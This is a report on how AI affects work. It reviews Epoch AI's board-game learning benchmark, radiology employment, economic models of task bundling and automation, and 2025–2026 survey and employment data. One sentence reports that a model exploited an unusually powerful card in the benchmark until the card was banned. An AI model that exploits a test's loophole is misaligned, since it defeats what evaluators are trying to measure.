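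Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found that in July 2026 the best models barely improved, even over 30 games. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when none are left. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, and random play lost 3.5. The models also tried few different decks, although the choice of deck could double the achievable score. They achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives when Epoch gave them an experienced player's advice, so failing to write good notes was only part of the problem.

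Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning separately from initial skill by comparing a model's score after eight practice games with its score without practice. In July, the gains from practice were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models achieved two or three more. GPT-6 Astra also discovered how to exploit one unusually powerful card, as the best human player had done, and Epoch then banned the card so that the test would measure broader skill.

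So models can now improve with practice without being retrained. But Epoch found that extending the test from 10 games to 18 added little, and an outside audit in July found that models often left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. The game is also the same each time and produces a score, whereas an editor's standards may change and much of their feedback is vague.

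If notes become good enough, AI will have an advantage that Patel also recognised. A company has to train each new employee separately, but it could give one model's notes to a thousand copies at once. Any mistaken lessons in those notes would spread just as quickly.

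## 2025 to 2026: From tasks to jobs, in economic argument and employment data

Tests on paid work measure how well AI does individual tasks, but employers hire people to do whole jobs. Radiology is the best-known example of the difference, because a famous forecast about it can now be checked against ten years of evidence.

### Radiologists, ten years on

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He expected software to outperform them within five years, or possibly ten (*Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, Chicago Booth Review, 2026). Since then, the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Hinton later said that he was talking only about analysing images.

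He was closer to being right about that. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 the US regulator had cleared over 700 radiology models. But most are built to address one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan shows a nodule, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. A model's accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans it was not trained on. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave in the image.

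Software that makes mistakes can also make doctors less accurate. In a 2004 trial, breast-screening specialists who read X-rays with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group who read the same X-rays without prompts found 68 per cent. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, apparently because the specialists took the absence of a prompt to mean the X-ray was clear. The software was primitive by today's standards, but Boston Consulting Group's consultants made much the same mistake with GPT-4.

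The need for someone to take responsibility has also helped radiologists keep their jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician gives the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone, because one faulty program could harm many patients. But IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, works without a doctor, and its maker promises to compensate clinics for its errors. The promise holds only if clinics follow the instructions, which exclude children, people already diagnosed with this damage and poor-quality photographs. A company can more easily accept responsibility when it can say exactly which cases its software handles.

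Reading images is also only part of the job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36 per cent of their time on it. The rest went to work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If software did all the reading and nobody had to check it, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many patients (1 divided by 0.64). Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if imaging grew by less than 56 per cent. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, and for them the time saved would be far greater.

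Imaging has grown by that much before. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital systems, and within a year radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27 per cent more productive with plain X-rays and 98 per cent more with CT scans. For patients sent home from an emergency department, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors ordered more scans per visit, and imaging per insured American rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. According to Mousa, no radiologists were laid off.

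None of this shows that AI caused the current shortage. Demand for most kinds of care has risen because Americans have got older and more of them have health insurance. The pattern of the first decade also may not continue in the next. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Kay Wu, 2026) explains that some systems can now draft a preliminary interpretation or suggest a diagnosis. The head of New York City's public hospitals has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" right now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes him but disagrees. If he is right, the rules now protect more of these jobs than the software's limits do.

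### What holds a job together

The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu draw a general argument from cases like this in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026). They argue that exposure scores can mislead because "labor markets price jobs, not tasks." *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, also by Garicano, Li and Wu, argues that what matters is how costly it is to take a task out of a job.

A summary of a talk that Garicano gave at Princeton lists three things that can make this costly: the need to synchronise actions, knowledge that carries over from one task to another, and results that an employer can only measure together. The warehouse's delivery coordinator illustrates all three. When an important shipment goes missing, she has to check the records while on the phone to the haulier. Sorting the late deliveries teaches her which hauliers are getting worse, and she uses this when she negotiates.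 If a customer leaves, the company can't easily tell whether bad sorting or a bad phone call was to blame, so it makes one person answerable for both.

Garicano also describes an "autonomy threshold", below which AI assists a person and above which it takes over. Coy reports in *May Your Job Be Messy* that the threshold is higher for messier work. AI is already crossing it for clean, checkable tasks, such as writing a routine contract clause. It mostly remains below the threshold for a store manager's job, because the thinking is tied up with physical work and dealing with people.

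Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, points out that a strong bundle can save the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. A senior lawyer may keep the client, the strategy and the responsibility, but stop hiring juniors to draft the documents. AI can also make it worthwhile to divide jobs differently, even if all it does is reduce the information lost when work passes between people. A new company can design its work around AI from the start, so it doesn't have to break up existing jobs.

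### When the remaining tasks become more valuable

Most exposure scores add up tasks as if automating one had no effect on the others. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, assume instead that task qualities multiply. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although thousands of other parts worked.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mathematics. A job has *n* tasks, and

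output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of task *n*

The worker has a fixed number of hours, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. Suppose a consultant has ten hours for two tasks, analysing data and persuading the client, and each hour adds one point of quality. Five hours on each gives an output of 5 × 5 = 25. If AI does the analysis at a quality of 4, the consultant can spend all ten hours on the client, and output rises to 4 × 10 = 40. If the AI's quality is 2, output is 2 × 10 = 20, which is lower than without AI.

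More generally, if AI takes over *k* of the *n* tasks, output rises as long as the AI's quality, as a fraction of what the worker achieved before, is greater than

(n − k) / n, to the power of (n − k) / k

This gives 50 per cent for the consultant. If AI takes over eight tasks out of ten, the figure is 67 per cent. Automation can therefore raise output, and usually the worker's pay, even when the machine is somewhat worse than the person at the tasks it takes over.

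The assumption about time makes the result look better than it should. The second five hours with a client probably achieve less than the first five, and an employer may prefer to pay for fewer hours. The multiplication can also lower the result. If the AI's analysis is wrong and nobody notices, good work with the client won't make up for it.

The model also helps explain which jobs are at risk. In Imas's example, automating one task costs $10 million. If the job has 19 other tasks, the employer still needs the worker afterwards. If it is the last task not yet automated, the employer saves the whole wage, so the investment is much more attractive. This is why Imas worries more about lorry drivers, most of whose work is driving, than about management consultants, even though consultants score far higher on exposure to language models.

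It also implies that automation may come in jumps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the order of tasks. Suppose AI can do the first and third steps of a process but not the second. A person has to do the second step and hand the work back, which uses up some of the time saved. Once AI can do the second step, it can do all three without stopping. A long period with few job losses is therefore weak evidence that the next improvement will have little effect.

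### New tasks

Economists have also asked what workers do after machines take over some of their tasks. In a series of papers, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe a race between automation, which moves tasks from people to machines, and the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage. For example, computers took over much of the adding up of accounts but also created work for programmers and network administrators.

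History gives some support to both optimists and pessimists. In 2018, 60 per cent of American jobs were in occupations that had not existed in 1940, according to Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*. But Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) estimates that new tasks offset automation for only part of that time. From 1947 to 1987, automation lowered the demand for labour by about 0.5 per cent a year, and new tasks raised it by about the same amount. From 1987 to 2017, automation lowered it by about 0.7 per cent a year, and new tasks raised it by only about 0.35 per cent. These estimates are indirect, inferred from labour's share of income in each industry, but they are a good reason not to assume that new tasks will arise automatically.

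Early signs of AI's effect on work are mixed. Allwork.Space's *Half of U.S. Adults Used AI Last Week* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey by Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, in which 20 per cent of full-time workers said AI had taken over parts of their job and 15 per cent said it had let them take on new kinds of work. These figures count people, so they don't measure how much work AI took over or created.

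### Eight tasks out of ten

Whether a more productive occupation grows or shrinks depends heavily on the *elasticity of demand*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and AI takes over eight of them at negligible cost. Each worker can now spend all their time on the other two, so output per worker rises fivefold. If the price falls in step, to a fifth of what it was, and the elasticity stays the same throughout, then

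new employment / old employment = 5ᵉ / 5

where e is the elasticity. An occupation that starts with 100 workers ends up like this:

| Elasticity of demand | Sales | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as much | 45 |
| 1 | 5 times as much | 100 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times as much | 224 |

The same technology, with exposure at 80 per cent in every row, can therefore cut employment by 55 per cent, leave it unchanged or more than double it.

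The example assumes that customers get the whole saving, which favors workers. If companies keep some of it as profit, or spend it on running the AI, the price might only halve. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, sales would then rise to 2.8 times their old level, and the occupation would need just 57 workers.

The elasticity of demand is also hard to know in advance, especially for such a large fall in price. David Autor thinks the demand for healthcare, education and computer code is almost limitless. Tawil doubts that companies would become twice as litigious if legal services cost half as much. Farming is the standard warning, since people eat only a little more when food gets cheaper, and farm employment collapsed as farms became more productive.

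If AI automates nine of the ten tasks, output per worker rises tenfold, and at an elasticity of 1.5 the occupation needs 316 workers. It needs none once AI automates the tenth task as well. A commenter on Imas's essay drew the same lesson from the O-ring model, that workers may become increasingly valuable and then suddenly lose their value.

### If AI can learn every task

People who expect AI to replace most workers usually accept that earlier technologies created new jobs. They argue that people got those jobs because machines couldn't do them, and that a system able to learn any task, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), could learn any new jobs too.

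In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Donghyun Suh model this by ranking tasks by complexity and letting machines do steadily more complex ones. If there are always enough more complex tasks, people can keep moving to them and wages may rise forever. If people can only do tasks up to a certain complexity, wages collapse once machines reach that limit. Wages may also start to fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than investment creates other uses for them. The disagreement is then about whether human work has such a limit and how close AI is to it. AI's success with unfamiliar games and unproved theorems makes it harder to say which tasks people would move to.

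Restrepo, who helped develop the theory of new tasks, reaches a less bleak conclusion about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can do all valuable work, including physical work, given enough computing power. He calls some of this work, such as producing energy and advancing science, a *bottleneck*, because the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as crafts, hospitality or perhaps academic economics, is *supplementary*, and the economy can grow without more of it.

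In the long run, computers do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, which Herbert Simon relied on when he predicted that people would still have jobs. Restrepo explains that if only people did some essential task, it would hold back everything else, because the supply of computers would keep growing but the supply of people wouldn't. It would then be worthwhile to use some of the computers for that task too.

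After that, a person's work is worth the computing power it saves. Suppose the economy has 100 workers and replacing each one takes 10 units of computing power, so their work is worth 1,000 units in total. If computers supply another 1,000 units, workers earn half of all income. If computers supply 99,000 units instead, the economy produces 50 times as much, but wages stay the same and the workers' share of income falls to 1 per cent. People may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating.

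Wages in this model stay above zero, and Restrepo expects them to be higher on average than before AGI. But they depend on the cost of replacing a person. If better software kept lowering that cost, wages would have to fall too. Restrepo rules this out in the long run by assuming that the computing power needed for each task eventually settles at a fixed level. The model also describes a very long run. By the figures Restrepo uses, the world's computers can do about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Together, the computers would match at most 100,000 brains, though an AI system may need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

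Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs covers the next few years, and he has also said that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years. He thinks AI will affect employment differently from earlier technologies because it is improving faster than they did, affects many occupations at once, and quickly overcomes its weaknesses, so displaced workers would have few other jobs to move to. More recently, he has argued that AI may also expand some kinds of work, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

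### Who disagrees about what

Tawil, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts the best-known views into three groups, according to their answers to two questions:

| Group | When will AI do many work tasks reliably? | How strongly will new jobs appear? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Within 5 to 10 years | Weakly | Amodei, Korinek |
| Patient | In more than 10 years | Moderately | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Acemoglu |
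| Excited | Views differ | Strongly | Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, Autor |

Amodei and Narayanan mainly disagree about what AI can do and how quickly employers will adopt it. Amodei and Andreessen, a technology investor, could agree on both points and still disagree about jobs, because Andreessen thinks technology never destroys jobs overall. Evidence about reasoning can therefore help settle Amodei's dispute with Narayanan, but not his dispute with Andreessen. Autor only partly belongs with the excited group, since he describes good outcomes as possible but does not forecast them.

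Tawil's paper, published in April 2026, supports the patient view with low scores on the Remote Labor Index and ARC-AGI-3, but both have risen sharply since then. The case for patience now depends more on reliability and on how slowly companies reorganise. Factories, for example, took over forty years to reorganise around electricity.

### Use at work

By May 2026, 45 per cent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33 per cent in August 2024. These figures come from a survey described in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Workers in the survey also see the ten most important tasks in their occupation and say which ones they use AI for. Use is widespread but shallow. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but fewer than 3 per cent of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them.

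Exposure scores predict about half of the variation in AI use between occupations, but some of their errors are large. They predict that 61 per cent of medical secretaries use AI, but only 16.8 per cent do, perhaps because they handle private records. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it about twice as much as predicted. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, so workers will probably use it for more tasks as they gain experience. The survey measures only use, so it can't show how AI affects employment or wages.

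A survey of 1,106 workers in July 2026 came closer to measuring substitution. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20 per cent said AI now handles all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common example was analysing data. These responses link a change in who does the work directly to AI, which most employment data can't do. But the survey didn't follow the coworkers, who may have moved on to other tasks or lost some of their income.

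Workers also reported that about one in six AI-assisted tasks takes longer than before. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 31 per cent of workers who had used AI in the last week said it had saved them one to two hours that week. Neither figure is a reliable measure of productivity, because both are self-reported and the developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

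Few workers in a YouGov survey said they had lost a job to AI, a result that an August article in Fortune (2026) described as surprising. About 9 per cent said they had gained a promotion or other advancement related to AI. But YouGov surveyed only people with jobs, so the results leave out anyone who had lost one to AI and was still looking for another. Employers' answers are similar. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects*, firms in the bank's region mostly report using AI to produce more with the staff they have, and expect little change in staffing over the next year.

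### Young workers in exposed jobs

An employer can reduce its staff without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this in records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In the November 2025 version, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. They found no similar fall among older workers.

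The 16 per cent fall is relative to employment in less exposed jobs. If employment in those jobs had grown by 10 per cent, a relative fall of 16 per cent would mean an actual fall of about 8 per cent (1.10 × 0.84 = 0.92). The figure also covers only one age group in one set of occupations, so it is compatible with low unemployment overall.

Critics have suggested other causes. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, and many of the most exposed young workers were programmers. The decline also began when ChatGPT was new and few companies had reorganised around it. The Budget Lab at Yale has found no sign of wider disruption in the mix of occupations. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers to official records and found that using chatbots had made almost no difference to people's earnings or hours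 two years after ChatGPT came out.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues answered some of these objections. The pattern remained when they left out technology firms and computing jobs, and when they compared workers within the same company, which removes anything that affects all of a company's staff equally. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and did not appear where they mostly use it to help them work. The Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs, so it could easily miss a fall in hiring.

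The comparisons make it plausible that AI has reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, but they can't show how much of the 16 per cent it caused. Nobody assigned AI to companies at random, so something else may have affected young people in these occupations in particular, such as remote work, which makes beginners harder to train.

A fall in beginners' jobs would also cause problems later. Jones, who runs training programmes at a San Francisco hospital system, warns in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (2026) that AI may be removing the routine work that beginners used to learn from. An employer that saves money by hiring fewer juniors today may, in ten years, have nobody able to check the AI's work.

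### Layoffs and call centres

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in December. Even if all were in the United States, they would average about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. The unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America, though hiring had stalled.

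The count relies on the reasons companies give. A chief executive may credit AI rather than admit that sales are weak or that the company hired too many people, which would inflate the count. Companies may also keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity, which would make the count too low, and it leaves out people they decided not to hire. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend. That number is larger, but those jobs end when construction does, and few laid-off graphic designers will be able to take them.

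Call centres offer a clearer test, because answering routine questions is one of the things language models do best. The data company Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment has fallen 5.3 per cent since its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries, at about the time AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries the company studied, half of the workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for lower pay.

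Demand for this work is probably inelastic, since few people would ring about a lost parcel more often just because calls were cheaper to answer. We would therefore expect employment to fall, as in the worked example. But Revelio's evidence is based on timing, and companies were also moving customers to apps and websites during these years. Some of the work lost in rich countries may also have moved abroad instead of to machines, since the Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times.

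### More code, slightly more software

Programmers have some of the most capable AI tools, and two studies from 2026 measured their output with these tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output using AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer did double. The share the company later had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up.

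The company combined AI with an order to produce more, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A developer who has to double the number of changes can also split one large change into two small ones.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to an MIT Sloan article from September 2026. Releases could rise less than coding activity because coding is only part of the work. If coding was originally about 36 per cent of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30 per cent. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, reviewing changes, and testing.

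The bundling and O-ring arguments predict this, because making one task faster moves the delay to the next task and makes the people who do that one more valuable. But neither study measured employment. If people want only slightly more software, a company could reach the same 30 per cent increase with fewer programmers. It would have to hire more only if demand grew faster than each programmer's output of finished software. Downloads have responded weakly, which suggests that demand has not grown that fast so far.
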